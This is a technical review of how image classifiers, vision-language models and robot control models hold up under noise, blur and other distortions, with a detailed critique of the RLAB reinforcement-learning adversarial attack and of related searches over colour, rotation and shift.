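The severity numbers are only a rough scale. Accuracy under elastic warping is 67.2% at severity 2 but 74.7% at severity 3, and snow also does slightly more harm at 2 than at 3. The losses also come from one small network trained on about 130,000 images, and models with more training data usually lose less accuracy. People also make more mistakes in strong noise, so not every error at severity 5 is specific to machines.

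### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and answers in words. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested eleven such models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. They used 49 alterations. Of these, 42 had low, middle and high strengths, and seven, such as turning the picture upside down, were either on or off, which made 133 settings in total. They applied these to 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, a general test of visual understanding, and 532 harder ones from MMMU-Pro, which covers academic subjects.

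The main results come from nine models that answered with a single letter. They averaged 88% on MMBench with clean pictures and about 41% without pictures, by guessing or from the wording of the question, so a distortion that destroyed a picture would lower accuracy by about 47 points. MMMU-Pro is much less useful here because the pictures raised accuracy by only 12 points, and one model did slightly better on distorted pictures than on clean ones.

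At low strength, most distortions made no practical difference on MMBench. In 304 of 378 combinations of a model and a distortion, the model lost at most 1 point, the study's threshold for a benign loss. With 869 questions, a difference of about 1 point for a single model could be due to chance.

Glass blur was the great exception. It shuffles pixels among their neighbours and smooths the result, and at low strength it cost the nine models 8.1 points on average. In two of them, Gemma 3 and the smallest InternVL, it cost 10.7. The next most harmful distortion at this strength was solarisation, which inverts the brightest values and cost 5.6 points. The average losses in two of the families, in points, show how different the picture is at high strength:

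| Distortion | Qwen3-VL, low | Qwen3-VL, high | InternVL3.5, low | InternVL3.5, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 7.1 |
| Enlargement | 2.3 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 30.6 |
| Elastic warping | 0.8 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 13.4 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 12.4 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Glass blur becomes less harmful as its strength increases. Saxena and colleagues take this as evidence that visible severity is a poor guide to difficulty, but the settings may offer a simpler explanation. The only setting they list for glass blur is the width of the smoothing, which rises from 0.5 to 1.3 pixels. If the pixel shuffling stays the same, stronger smoothing hides more of the jagged edges left by the shuffling, so the "high" image may be the less damaged one.

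The loss of around 30 points from enlargement is also odd, because enlarging a picture six times should remove no information if the whole picture is still shown. The loss more likely comes from a later step that fits the picture into the model, such as cropping, in which case part of the loss is due to missing content.

The authors conclude that the models cope well with changes of tone, noise and compression but poorly with anything that disturbs the spatial arrangement. They suggest this is because the models process pictures in patches, whose statistics shift when pixels move. The evidence for tone and compression is good. Reducing brightness to a tenth changes a uniformly mid-grey picture of 224 × 224 pixels by an L2 distance of about 175, yet it lowered the nine models' accuracy by only 1.6 points on average. Elsewhere the paper reports a drop of 4.0 points for the three Qwen models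 alone. The lower figure is more believable, because those three models changed from a right answer to a wrong one on only about 3% of questions.

The evidence on noise is weaker, because Saxena and colleagues' "high" setting for Gaussian noise is a sigma of only 0.10, which falls between severities 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C. At their low setting, 0.02, the models scored 0.1 or 0.2 points higher than on clean pictures. At 0.10, Gaussian noise was not among the five most harmful distortions for any model on MMBench. DeiT-S also loses only about 6 points at that strength, and it collapses only at strengths that Saxena and colleagues did not test. Their results therefore do not show that vision-language models withstand severe noise any better than an ordinary classifier.

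Some of the losses may not be errors. Turning pictures upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, inverting their colours by 10.1 and mirroring them by 6.9. If a question asks which object is on the left, or what colour a car is, these changes can alter the correct answer. When they do, they would not count as adversarial perturbations. Noise and moderate blur rarely change the correct answer.

The paper also shows how mCE can be misleading. It uses Gemma 3 instead of AlexNet as the baseline, and the best model on MMBench, Qwen3-VL-30B, scores 62.9%. But on clean questions, Qwen3-VL-30B has an error rate of 9.3% and Gemma 3 has one of 14.7%, a ratio of 63%, so nearly all of Qwen3-VL-30B's apparent advantage in robustness comes from its better accuracy on clean images.

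Letting a model reason at length before answering did not help much. Two Qwen models that do so lost 1.8 and 3.0 points on MMBench, averaged over all 133 settings. The same-size versions that answer directly lost about 1.9 and 2.5 points.

All eleven models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and the largest has 30 billion parameters. The results therefore do not indicate how the larger commercial models of 2026 perform under graded noise and blur.

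Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, studied two models small enough for phones and other devices. They were Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, and SmolVLM2, which has half a billion parameters. Erol picked 100 pictures on which both had answered correctly and applied Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels. Each model then got three wrong.

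The 95% confidence interval for that loss runs from 0 to 7 points, so the blur may have had no effect. The blur was also milder than its setting suggests, because Erol computed it on blocks of 5 × 5 pixels, which cut off the outer part of the bell curve and reduced the standard deviation to about 1.3 pixels. An uncompressed version of the Qwen model lost nothing, but the difference between the two versions was only three pictures, too few to show that compression makes a model more sensitive to blur.

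### Robots that see through noise

Distorted images can do more harm in robot control than in classification. A classifier gives one answer, but a robot repeatedly chooses its next movement from camera images, so an early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

In *StableVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several of these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. They applied 18 or 19 distortions from a library that follows ImageNet-C, at severities 3, 4 and 5, and ran 500 trials for each group of tasks. They left out severities 1 and 2, so the results don't show how the models handle mild distortions.

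VLA-Adapter, which has half a billion parameters, completed 96.8% of the object-handling tasks with clean images. Its average success rate across the distortions fell to 71.0% at severity 3 and 29.3% at severity 5. On the longest tasks, it fell from 94.4% to 63.5% and then 26.2%. OpenPi-0.5, which has 3 billion parameters and was trained on much more data, did better but still dropped from 92.0% to 47.7% on the longest tasks at severity 5.

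Results varied widely between distortions, which the averages don't show. With Gaussian noise at severity 3, VLA-Adapter completed 97.2% of the object-handling tasks, the same share as with clean images. It completed 53.8% at severity 4 and none at severity 5. With defocus blur, it completed 5.0% at severity 3 and none at higher severities.

Fu and colleagues traced much of the weakness to the component that translates visual features into a form the language model can use. They replaced it with one designed to suppress features that vary independently of the others, as noise tends to. Without training on any of the test distortions, the new model completed 64.8% of the object-handling tasks under the strongest noise, where VLA-Adapter had completed none. It completed 72.8% under defocus blur at severity 3. The model's design evidently has a large effect on how much damage a given amount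 of noise does.

The authors also tried four tasks on a real two-armed robot, such as pouring water and packing a doll into a box. They added Gaussian noise and defocus blur to the camera images in software, and separately smeared oil on the lens or covered it with plastic. With noise at severities 2 to 4, OpenPi-0.5's success rate fell by 60 to 63 points, depending on the task. It fell by 17 to 33 points with blur at severities 3 to 5, and by 10 to 30 points with oil.

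Noise did more harm than blur on the real robot, the opposite of VLA-Adapter's results on the simulated object tasks at severity 3. This is possibly because real cameras are never perfectly sharp, so a model trained on their images has already been exposed to some blur. But each condition had only ten trials per severity, so a single failure changes the result by 10 points, and the comparison is too coarse to be conclusive. Of these distortions, only the oil and the plastic cover did not come from a formula. The oil did less harm than the digital noise, though it is unclear which severity of noise a smear of oil corresponds to.

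### Random noise and computed perturbations on the same network

Akkaya and colleagues tested their DeiT-S networks with both Gaussian noise and a white-box attack. Noise with a sigma of 0.1, which has an L2 norm of about 39, lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 74.8%. The attack, with an L2 limit of 1.0, or about a thirty-ninth of the noise's norm, lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 42.7%, a drop about six times as large.

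The network classified 74.8% of the pictures correctly in noise but only 42.7% under attack. At least 32% of all the pictures therefore passed the noise test even though a change of norm 1.0 was enough to make the network misclassify them. A person might overlook a change that small, since it alters a typical pixel value by less than 1 step out of 255, while noise with a sigma of 0.1 is plain to see.

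An error on a single noisy copy of a picture is also poor evidence of how close that picture's nearest error is. Ford and colleagues needed many noisy copies of each picture to estimate that distance. A benchmark such as ImageNet-C has one copy of each picture per severity, so its scores are averages over pictures. They are a reasonable basis for predicting how often a camera with similar noise will cause errors, but not for deciding whether some small perturbation would cause an error on a given photograph.

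Robustness to attacks and robustness to random distortions do not always improve together. Akkaya and colleagues designed a network that fully processes only some of the patches in each picture, and they trained versions with different targets for the share of patches processed. The version with a 20% target had the highest accuracy under the attack of norm 1.0, at 63.8%, but the lowest average accuracy on randomly distorted pictures, at 48.2%. With a 100% target, the figures were 53.2% and 62.9%. Part of the 20% version's advantage under attack may be illusory, because the network makes a yes-or-no choice about each patch, and such choices make gradient-based attacks less effective.

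Sarkar and colleagues used fainter noise than any of these tests. Spread evenly over the whole picture, their average noise would have less than a third of the sigma of the mildest setting in VLM-RobustBench, where the models answered as well as on clean pictures. If noise this faint regularly fools a classifier, most of the effect must come from the search for where to put it.

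## An attack that adds Gaussian noise patch by patch

Sarkar and colleagues call their search RLAB. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *Measuring Robustness with Black-Box Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 workshop paper, describes an early version that added only Gaussian noise. Later versions added blur, brightness changes and dead pixels.

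### How the search works

RLAB starts from a 224 × 224-pixel picture that the classifier labels correctly. It divides the picture into squares of 2 × 2 pixels, which gives 112 × 112 = 12,544 patches with 12 colour values each. It also draws a fixed stock of small noise masks from a normal distribution, all at the same noise level. As Sarkar and colleagues described the method in 2023, each step then runs as follows:

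1. The program picks one mask at random, tries it on every patch and records how far the classifier's probability for the correct label moves. It also tests the effect of removing noise that it added earlier.
2. It sorts the patches into two lists. One starts with the patches where adding noise does the most damage, the other with those where removing noise costs the attack least.
3. The agent chooses a number N, up to 8.
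4. The program adds noise to the first N + 1 patches on the first list and restores the first N patches on the second.
5. The classifier labels the new picture. The search ends if the label is wrong or the program has reached its limit of 3,500 steps.

The agent bases its choice on a state made up of the two lists, the current class probabilities, and the L2 norm at each of the last four steps. The state does not include the photograph, and the agent does not choose the patches, because the ranking already determines them. In the 2025 version, the agent chooses the numbers of additions and removals separately, with more additions than removals.

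One variant of an earlier attack, *PatchAttack* (2020), gave its agent more to decide than RLAB does. The agent places single-coloured rectangles by choosing the coordinates of their corners. *AutoAttacker*, by Tsingenopoulos, Preuveneers and Joosen, also used reinforcement learning for black-box attacks, so RLAB had more than the one predecessor its developers acknowledged in 2023.

After each step the agent receives a reward. It depends on "probability dilution", or PD, which measures how far probability has moved from the correct class to others. Sarkar and colleagues define it in 2025 as

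PD = −1/log(1/p_g) + 1/log(1/p₁) + … + 1/log(1/p_n),

where p_g is the probability of the correct class and p₁ to p_n are the probabilities of its n strongest rivals. With natural logarithms, the term 1/log(1/p) is 9.5 at a probability of 0.9, 1.4 at 0.5 and 0.4 at 0.1. PD therefore responds most strongly when the classifier starts to lose a confident answer. The reward is the change in PD divided by the change in the L2 norm:

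R = ΔPD / ΔL2.

If two actions shift the probabilities equally, but one adds half as much to the norm, that action earns twice the reward. When a step removes more noise than it adds, ΔL2 is negative, so an action that both confuses the classifier and makes the picture cleaner would receive a negative reward. The papers do not explain whether the program treats this case differently.

The agent is a Dueling DQN, a neural network that estimates the total future reward of each possible action. It does this by adding the value of the current state to the advantage of taking that action there. Each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 5%, so a reward about 14 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one.

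Once the classifier mislabels the image, the attack removes noise from one patch at a time, starting where it can reduce the norm most for the least loss of PD, and keeps the label wrong throughout. The resulting image is closer to the decision boundary than the one the search produced.

Learning accounts for only part of the attack's efficiency. When Sarkar and colleagues replaced the agent with a tuned rule for N, the attack needed 210 queries on average and reached a mean L2 norm of 5.62. The agent reduced the queries by about a fifth, to 169, and the norm by just over a quarter, to 4.03. The attack was already strong with the fixed rule because it used the same ranking of patches.

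### Why removal is supposed to replace a tree search

Sarkar and colleagues compare the attack to a board game. A chess program examines its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own next moves, and so on. If there are N options at each level and the program looks d levels ahead, it may have to consider N^d sequences. With 12,544 patches, looking two steps ahead would mean about 157 million sequences.

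RLAB looks only one step ahead, which takes about N tests. The authors argue that this is enough because, unlike a chess player, the attacker can take back a bad move. If noise added earlier has become useless, RLAB removes it and uses another patch. They consider this equivalent to replaying all the moves in one step.

This is a reasonable argument if the patches act independently. There is no opponent, and adding noise to patches A and B gives the same picture in either order. If the decision boundary is also flat, the effects of the patches add up, so the best set consists of the patches that are best individually, and looking further ahead would gain nothing.

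But two patches might have little effect separately and a large effect together. Neither would rank highly, so RLAB could miss a pair that a tree search would find. Removing noise corrects some earlier mistakes but doesn't help the program find such a pair. The papers do not compare RLAB with an actual tree search, so "equivalent" is an untested assumption about the classifier.

### Results on ImageNet

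Sarkar and colleagues used 80% of ImageNet's validation pictures to train the agent and took their test pictures from the rest. The main test used 1,000 pictures and ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, with a limit of 3,500 queries per picture. RLAB succeeded on every picture. The authors compare it with other black-box attacks, including these:

| Attack | Mean queries | L2 norm | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
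| RLAB, 2023 paper | 169 | 4.01 (mean) | 100% |
| RLAB, 2025 paper | 178 | 2.48 (mean), 4.74 (highest) | 100% |
| LeBA | 178.7 | 16.37 | 99.9% |
| CG-Attack | 210 | not given | 97.3% |
| Square Attack | 401 | 5 | 99.8% |
| EigenBA | 518 | 3.6 (mean) | 98% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1,665 | 3.98 (mean) | 98.6% |

By these figures, RLAB needed 58% fewer queries than *Square Attack* in 2023. A companion paper by Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, *Robustness with Query-efficient Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning*, reports a 42% improvement, apparently because RLAB's 169 queries are 42% of *Square Attack*'s 401.

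RLAB's lead was smaller on Inception-V3, where it needed 132 queries against 139 for CG-Attack. On VGG-16, RLAB needed 98 queries and CG-Attack needed 77, so the claim that RLAB beats all other attacks by a large margin does not hold there. On CIFAR-10 pictures, RLAB needed 60 queries and reached a mean L2 norm of 1.3.

RLAB's mean norm of 2.48, against 5 for *Square Attack*, partly reflects different goals. *Square Attack* uses the full norm it is allowed, whereas RLAB is designed to keep the norm small and includes a cleanup step afterwards. SimBA-DCT and EigenBA, with means of 3.98 and 3.6, are fairer comparisons on this measure, and RLAB's 2023 mean of 4.01 was slightly worse than both.

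That makes the fall from 4.01 to 2.48 important, and the papers do not explain it. The clean-up can't be the reason, because the 2023 paper already describes it. The other results don't show a general improvement either. At noise levels of 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.01, the 2023 and 2025 papers report identical query counts and mean norms (4.42, 5.31 and 6.24). Only the row for the chosen level, 0.005, has changed, along with the 2 × 2 row in the table of patch sizes.

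The group may have improved the attack and rerun only its preferred setting. If so, the 2025 tables compare a newer version at one setting with an older version at all the others.

The 2024 paper by Sarkar and colleagues already gives the mean of 2.48, but it states that all its ImageNet experiments used 8 × 8 patches. The 2025 paper reports a mean of 17.52 for that patch size.

RLAB also needed surprisingly few extra queries to produce a particular wrong label, which is usually much harder than producing any wrong label. On Inception-V3, the query count rose from 352 to 1,112 for *Square Attack* and from 139 to 2,447 for CG-Attack, but only from 132 to 180 for RLAB. The 2025 paper does not give the norm of these perturbations, so it's unclear whether RLAB needed more noise to keep the count low.

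### Other distortions and larger patches

The attack succeeded on all the pictures with each of the four distortions, but the perturbations differed greatly in size:

| Distortion | Mean queries | Mean L2 norm | Highest L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 166 | 2.48 | 4.74 |
| Brightness | 266 | 3.93 | 6.94 |
| Gaussian blur | 201 | 5.33 | 9.3 |
| Dead pixels | 75 | 13.58 | 21.16 |

Only Gaussian noise stayed below the usual limit of 5 on every picture. Blur exceeded it on average, and dead pixels far exceeded it. The 2024 claim that simple distortions are competitive with leading attacks in L2 norm is therefore supported by only one of the four distortions.

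However, even a small share of dead pixels produces a large L2 norm. In a mid-grey area, a norm of 13.58 corresponds to about 250 black pixels out of 50,176, or half a percent of the picture. The brightness results are less certain than the others because another table in the 2025 paper lists 6.94 as the average norm, not the highest.

Patch size had an even stronger effect than the type of distortion. With Gaussian noise, the 2025 results were:

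| Patch size | Patches in the picture | Mean queries | Mean L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 12,544 | 178 | 2.48 |
| 4 × 4 | 3,136 | 197 | 11.29 |
| 8 × 8 | 784 | 188 | 17.52 |
| 16 × 16 | 196 | 133 | 32.16 |
| 32 × 32 | 49 | 114 | 63.45 |

At 32 × 32, the mean norm is about 26 times as large as at 2 × 2. Whole-picture noise with a sigma of 0.16, between severities 2 and 3 of ImageNet-C, has the same norm. Adding one layer of RLAB's noise to the entire picture would give a norm of only 27, so the program must have added noise to the same patches repeatedly.

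With large patches, RLAB needs noise about as strong as that in an ordinary corruption test, though unlike a random test, it succeeds on every picture. The small norm in the headline result depends on placing the noise very precisely.

### What counts as a query

This precision depends on ranking the patches. To measure how noise in one patch affects the probability, the program has to run the classifier on a picture with noise in that patch. Ranking 12,544 patches therefore takes 12,544 queries, more than three times the limit of 3,500, before the agent makes its first choice.

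The reported 178 queries therefore can't include the patch tests, and seem to be steps. The 2024 paper writes "steps (queries)" as if the two were the same, and the training algorithm stops at 3,500 iterations, which is also the query limit. The table of patch sizes also suggests this, since increasing the patch size from 2 × 2 to 32 × 32 cuts the number of patches by a factor of 256, but the reported queries fall only from 178 to 114.

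The text and the printed algorithm differ on how often the tests take place. In the text, they happen at every step, so an average attack would need 178 × 12,544, or about 2.2 million, outputs. The algorithm calculates sensitivity before the loop, which would mean one round of tests per picture and about 12,700 outputs in total. Even this lower figure is about 32 times the 401 queries of *Square Attack*. Both totals are calculated from the published settings, since Sarkar and colleagues do not report how many pictures the classifier processed.

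They do address how much computation the tests need, in a passage headed "Inexpensive Query on a GPU", which describes the sensitivity analysis as a "fully parallelized one-shot filter operation" that takes a few cycles on a graphics processor. Adding a mask to all the patches may well be that fast. But if the program adds it to all of them in a single picture, the classifier returns a single set of probabilities, which can't show which patch was responsible. To rank the patches, the program needs a separate picture for each one, and the classifier has to process them all, though running them in parallel saves time.

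Whether this matters depends on who is using RLAB. A company testing its own classifier on its own hardware can compute millions of outputs, and the paper's point about speed is fair in that case. An attacker who pays a web service for each picture can't afford that many. Sarkar and colleagues rank RLAB against attacks designed for the attacker's situation, where each picture sent counts as one query, so their claim that RLAB needs the fewest queries is not supported.

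The count also leaves out training, in which the agent learns from the classifier's outputs on the training pictures (about 40,000 photographs for ImageNet). An attacker could train the agent once and use it in many later attacks, but *Square Attack* needs no training.

By contrast, the attack in *Adversarial Agents* (Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) makes exactly one query per step. Its agent picks five colour values in a small picture and changes each by at most 0.05, without first testing every position. They trained the agent on half of the CIFAR-10 test pictures and attacked the other half, with an L2 limit of 0.3. Against ResNet-50 it succeeded on 59% of the pictures with an average of 315 queries, while *Square Attack* succeeded on 53% with 335. Against a vision transformer it succeeded on 28%, compared with 31% for *Square Attack*.

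These figures can't be compared directly with RLAB's 100% success rate on CIFAR-10, because RLAB's mean norm there was more than four times as large as their limit. They do suggest that learning gives a modest advantage when every output an attack uses is counted.

Domico and colleagues cite the 2023 work on RLAB but did not rerun it. They class it among attacks that treat each picture as a separate problem, which is not quite right, since RLAB's agent also learns from one set of pictures and attacks another. No group outside Hewlett Packard Enterprise appears to have published a replication or detailed criticism of RLAB, so the success rates and norms rest on the developers' own tests.

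### Whether the result is still Gaussian noise

RLAB draws every mask it adds from a normal distribution, but an image with noise in a few chosen places is different from one with noise throughout. Sarkar and colleagues do not report how many patches contain noise at the end, though the number can be estimated from the settings in their papers.

If the noise level of 0.005 is a variance, as labelled, sigma is about 0.071. A patch has 12 colour values, so one layer of noise on it has an L2 norm of about √12 × 0.071 = 0.245. The norm for k such patches is 0.245√k, and therefore

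k = (2.48 / 0.245)² ≈ 102.

About 100 of the 12,544 patches, or 0.8% of the picture, would account for the mean norm of 2.48. The 2023 mean of 4.01 would correspond to about 270 patches, and the highest norm of 4.74 to about 375, or 3% of the picture. If some patches received several layers of noise, the patch counts would be lower.

The estimate fits how the search works. In the 2023 version, each step adds noise to one more patch than it removes noise from, so around 170 steps should leave noise in about 170 patches, and the clean-up then removes some of it. If 0.005 were the standard deviation, a norm of 2.48 would require more than 20,000 patches with one layer of noise each, and the picture doesn't have that many.

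However, the reported L-infinity norm of 0.07 fits poorly. Among 1,200 normal draws with a sigma of 0.071, the largest would typically be about 0.23. For the largest to be only 0.07, normal noise with an L2 norm of 2.48 would have to be much fainter and cover around 1,700 patches, far more than 178 steps should produce. Since 0.07 is almost exactly sigma, the table may give the strength of the noise instead of the largest change. Or the program may limit the values in its masks, in which case they are not strictly Gaussian.

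Sarkar and colleagues attribute their method's L-infinity norm, which is slightly above the competing methods' limit of 0.05, to its focus on vulnerable regions. This is consistent with sparse, fairly strong noise. Inside a noisy patch, a typical pixel value changes by about 18 steps out of 255, close to the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, while most of the photograph stays clean.

RLAB's noise differs from camera sensor noise, which affects every pixel and does not depend on the classifier. The noise is so closely tied to the classifier that RLAB's developers, Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, use it to explain the classifier's decisions. In their short paper *Robustness and Visual Explanation for Black Box Image, Video, and ECG Signal* (2024), they observe that the agent adds distortion to the region belonging to the predicted class, so the distorted patches, unlike randomly placed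 noise, can serve as a rough map of the object.

The search selects favourable noise as well as favourable places. Suppose that the decision boundary is flat and every patch is equally important to the classifier. A random mask on one patch then typically moves the picture 0.071/112, or about 0.0006, towards or away from the boundary. The best match for the mask among the 12,544 patches moves the picture about three times as far, and always towards the boundary. A hundred patches chosen this way move it about 0.19, using noise with a total norm of 2.45. Random noise of the same norm over the whole picture would typically move it only 0.006, in either direction.

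Selection therefore makes the noise about thirty times as effective, even when no region is especially sensitive. A perturbation computed directly from the same flat boundary would need a norm of only 0.19 to cover the same distance, so RLAB is stronger than random noise but weaker than a true worst-case attack. The calculation also helps explain why larger patches require a larger norm. With only 49 patches of 32 × 32 pixels, the program has far fewer matches to choose from, and covering the same distance would take a norm of about 11. The reported increase is steeper than that, perhaps because adding noise repeatedly to the same patch uses the norm inefficiently.

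A control experiment that added the same amount of noise to the same number of patches, but chose the patches at random, could show how much of the effect comes from the search. The papers don't report one. Without it, RLAB's success is evidence that an optimiser can build an adversarial perturbation from small pieces of Gaussian noise, but not that a classifier would often fail on a photograph with a little Gaussian noise.

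The other distortions also differ from their natural counterparts when applied patch by patch. An out-of-focus lens does not blur only scattered squares of 2 × 2 pixels, and a darker room does not dim only those squares. Dead pixels come closest to their natural counterpart because sensor elements do fail at isolated points. But a failed element affects the same position in every photograph, while RLAB chooses new positions for each one.

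### Retraining on the attacked pictures

Sarkar and colleagues also used RLAB's attacked pictures to make classifiers more robust, training each classifier on them for five more passes through the data at a reduced learning rate. RLAB needed more steps and perturbations with a larger L2 norm to fool the retrained classifiers, on both CIFAR-10 and Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of 101 kinds of object.

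They then compared this with retraining on pictures from SimBA and *Square Attack*. They ran each of these two attacks against a ResNet-50 retrained on the other attack's pictures and against one retrained on RLAB's. The error rates, in per cent, were:

| Attack | Data | Retrained on the other attack | Retrained on RLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | CIFAR-10 | 99.80 | 7.81 |
| SimBA | Caltech-101 | 2.15 | 1.37 |
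| Square Attack | CIFAR-10 | 55.83 | 51.61 |
| Square Attack | Caltech-101 | 32.77 | 28.75 |

RLAB fooled the classifiers retrained on the two competing attacks 89% to 98% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 75% of the time on Caltech-101.

The authors emphasise that, on CIFAR-10, SimBA fools the RLAB-trained classifier only 7.81% of the time, whereas RLAB fools the SimBA-trained one 88.60% of the time. That comparison changes both the attack and the classifier, so it may only show that RLAB is the stronger attack. It is better to compare classifiers under the same attack. Retraining on RLAB then has a huge advantage against SimBA on CIFAR-10, but an advantage of only 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points in the other three cases. The comparison leaves out a classifier without retraining, so it does not show how much any of the methods helped.

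The last test compared error rates on clean pictures with those on the randomly distorted pictures of CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C. Averaged over three classifiers, the error rate was 8.8 points higher on the distorted pictures after retraining on RLAB's pictures and 13.1 points higher after training with AugMix, which blends several altered versions of each picture. The gap was 27.3 points for Mixup and 29.3 for CutMix, which both combine different pictures.

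This is the most encouraging of the retraining results, because the test pictures were not made to fool any particular classifier. But CIFAR-10-C includes Gaussian noise, which RLAB used in its main experiments, and two other kinds of noise, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with noise. The RLAB paper gives neither the error rates on clean pictures nor the scores for each distortion, so readers can't check whether the retrained classifiers also improved on blur, fog or JPEG compression. It also doesn't compare RLAB with retraining on random Gaussian noise, which would take much less computation and would show whether the search added anything.

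## Other searches over noise, blur, colour and position

RLAB's published results do not separate the effect of the noise from the effect of the search. Other groups have searched over simple distortions with far fewer choices, and some also measured the distortions' effect without a search.

Each of these attacks uses a rule T to turn the picture x into T(x; θ), where θ is a list of settings, and searches within some limits for settings that make the classifier return a label other than y. The number of settings in θ ranges from one to about 100,000, depending on the attack.

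Except for a set of attacks from 2025, the tests date from 2017 to 2020 and use networks that are now old. They are better evidence of how random distortions compare with searched ones on the same network than of how often a current model would fail.

### One setting: strength

Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, describe a free software package that includes attacks with Gaussian noise, random black and white pixels, Gaussian blur and reduced contrast. The program chooses only the strength s, and it looks for the lowest one that changes the label:

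s* = min { s : label of T(x; s) ≠ y }.

The useful result is the distortion strength at which the label changes, because almost any picture's label will change if the distortion is strong enough. Removing all contrast, for example, leaves a plain grey rectangle. A new label for that rectangle is not an error in the usual sense, since a person could not name the object either. The search does not check whether a person could still recognise the object, so users have to decide how much distortion is acceptable before the original label stops being correct.

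Rauber and colleagues define a model's robustness as the average size of the smallest perturbation that fools it. They recommend running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest perturbation found, because a single attack may fail and make a weak model look robust. Noise will rarely be the smallest, since it must be much larger than a computed perturbation to fool the model. The noise and blur attacks are more useful for narrower questions, such as how much blur a classifier tolerates on a given photograph.

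A search over strength alone does not affect how natural the distortion looks. The search does not set the distortion's location, so a picture it blurs looks like any other picture with the same amount of blur.

### Two settings: hue and saturation

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, changed the colours of whole pictures. They first converted each pixel from red, green and blue to hue (its position on the colour wheel), saturation (how strong the colour is) and value (the largest of the three original numbers). Their attack shifts the hue of every pixel by the same amount δ_H and the saturation by the same amount δ_S:

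minimise |δ_S| subject to H′ = (H + δ_H) mod 1, S′ = clip(S + δ_S), V′ = V and label of x′ ≠ y.

The program tries up to 1,000 random pairs of hue and saturation shifts. It draws each hue shift from the whole colour wheel, but starts with no saturation shift and gradually widens the permitted range.

A hue shift can have a very large L2 norm. Moving the hue by a third of the wheel turns a pure red pixel (1, 0, 0) into a pure green one (0, 1, 0), a distance of √2. If all 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 picture change like this, the norm is 317, more than sixty times the usual black-box limit of 5. The shapes survive because every pixel's hue shifts by the same amount. Neighbouring pixels of the same colour still match, so no new edges appear inside an object, and most edges between light and dark areas remain because V does not change. These edges can become weaker or stronger, though, because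 V is not the same as perceived brightness. For example, pure yellow looks much lighter than pure blue, although their V is equal.

On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced VGG16's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%, and that of a network trained to resist small, norm-bounded pixel changes from 87.3% to 8.4% (the paper's introduction gives 8.6%). That training therefore gave almost no protection against a change of colour. Training VGG16 on colour-shifted pictures raised its accuracy under attack to 69.1%.

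A single random hue shift made VGG16 misclassify just over 14% of the pictures. The rest of the attack's success came from later tries, which could also change the saturation more, so it was not due to repetition alone.

Hosseini and Poovendran call their altered images smooth and natural-looking, but they did not test this with viewers. The images are smooth because the attack adds no grain. Whether they look natural depends on the object, since a car can be almost any colour but a frog can't. A positive saturation shift also tints areas that had no colour, such as a grey road. In CIFAR-10, shape is enough to identify the object, so the correct label stays the same. But ImageNet has separate classes for lemons and oranges, and a change of hue could make the original label doubtful.

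### Three settings: rotation and shift

The clearest comparison of random and searched distortions comes from Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. They rotated each picture by an angle α and moved it by a pixels horizontally and b pixels vertically, so that the pixel at (u, v) went to

u′ = u cos α − v sin α + a, v′ = u sin α + v cos α + b.

The angle could be up to 30 degrees in either direction and the shift up to about 10% of the picture's width, which meant 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. They compared one random setting with three kinds of search. The most thorough tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles and 25 shifts. The accuracy of ordinarily trained networks, in per cent, was:

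| Settings tried | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered picture) | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random setting | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of 10 random settings | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Worst of all 775 settings | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the gradient search did about as well as a single random guess, even though it used the network's internal parameters. Ten random guesses, which need no knowledge of the network, worked far better. Gradients are very effective when an attacker can change every pixel value, but they work poorly for angle and shift because the model's loss has many separate peaks as these vary, most of them too low to cause an error.

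The results also show a limit of the earlier calculation about repeated draws. If every ImageNet picture were equally likely to fail after one random change, accuracy after ten tries would be about 12%, but the measured accuracy was 48%. The pictures differ greatly in how vulnerable they are. According to Engstrom and colleagues, most failed at only a few settings, while a significant share failed at 20% or more.

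When an attack has only three settings, researchers can search almost every combination. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that the grid search finds the most errors, and a finer grid of 7,500 combinations lowered accuracy only slightly further. A classifier that passes such a search very probably has few errors left within those limits. Researchers cannot run a comparable check for an attack that can change 150,528 values separately.

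Tilted cameras and off-centre objects are common, so rotations and translations seem more natural than the hue shifts. But rotating a picture leaves empty corners, which Engstrom and colleagues filled with black. To test whether losing content at the edges caused the errors, they placed each picture on a larger black canvas so that nothing was cut off, and trained new networks on the padded pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet under the grid search was even lower, at 15.4%.

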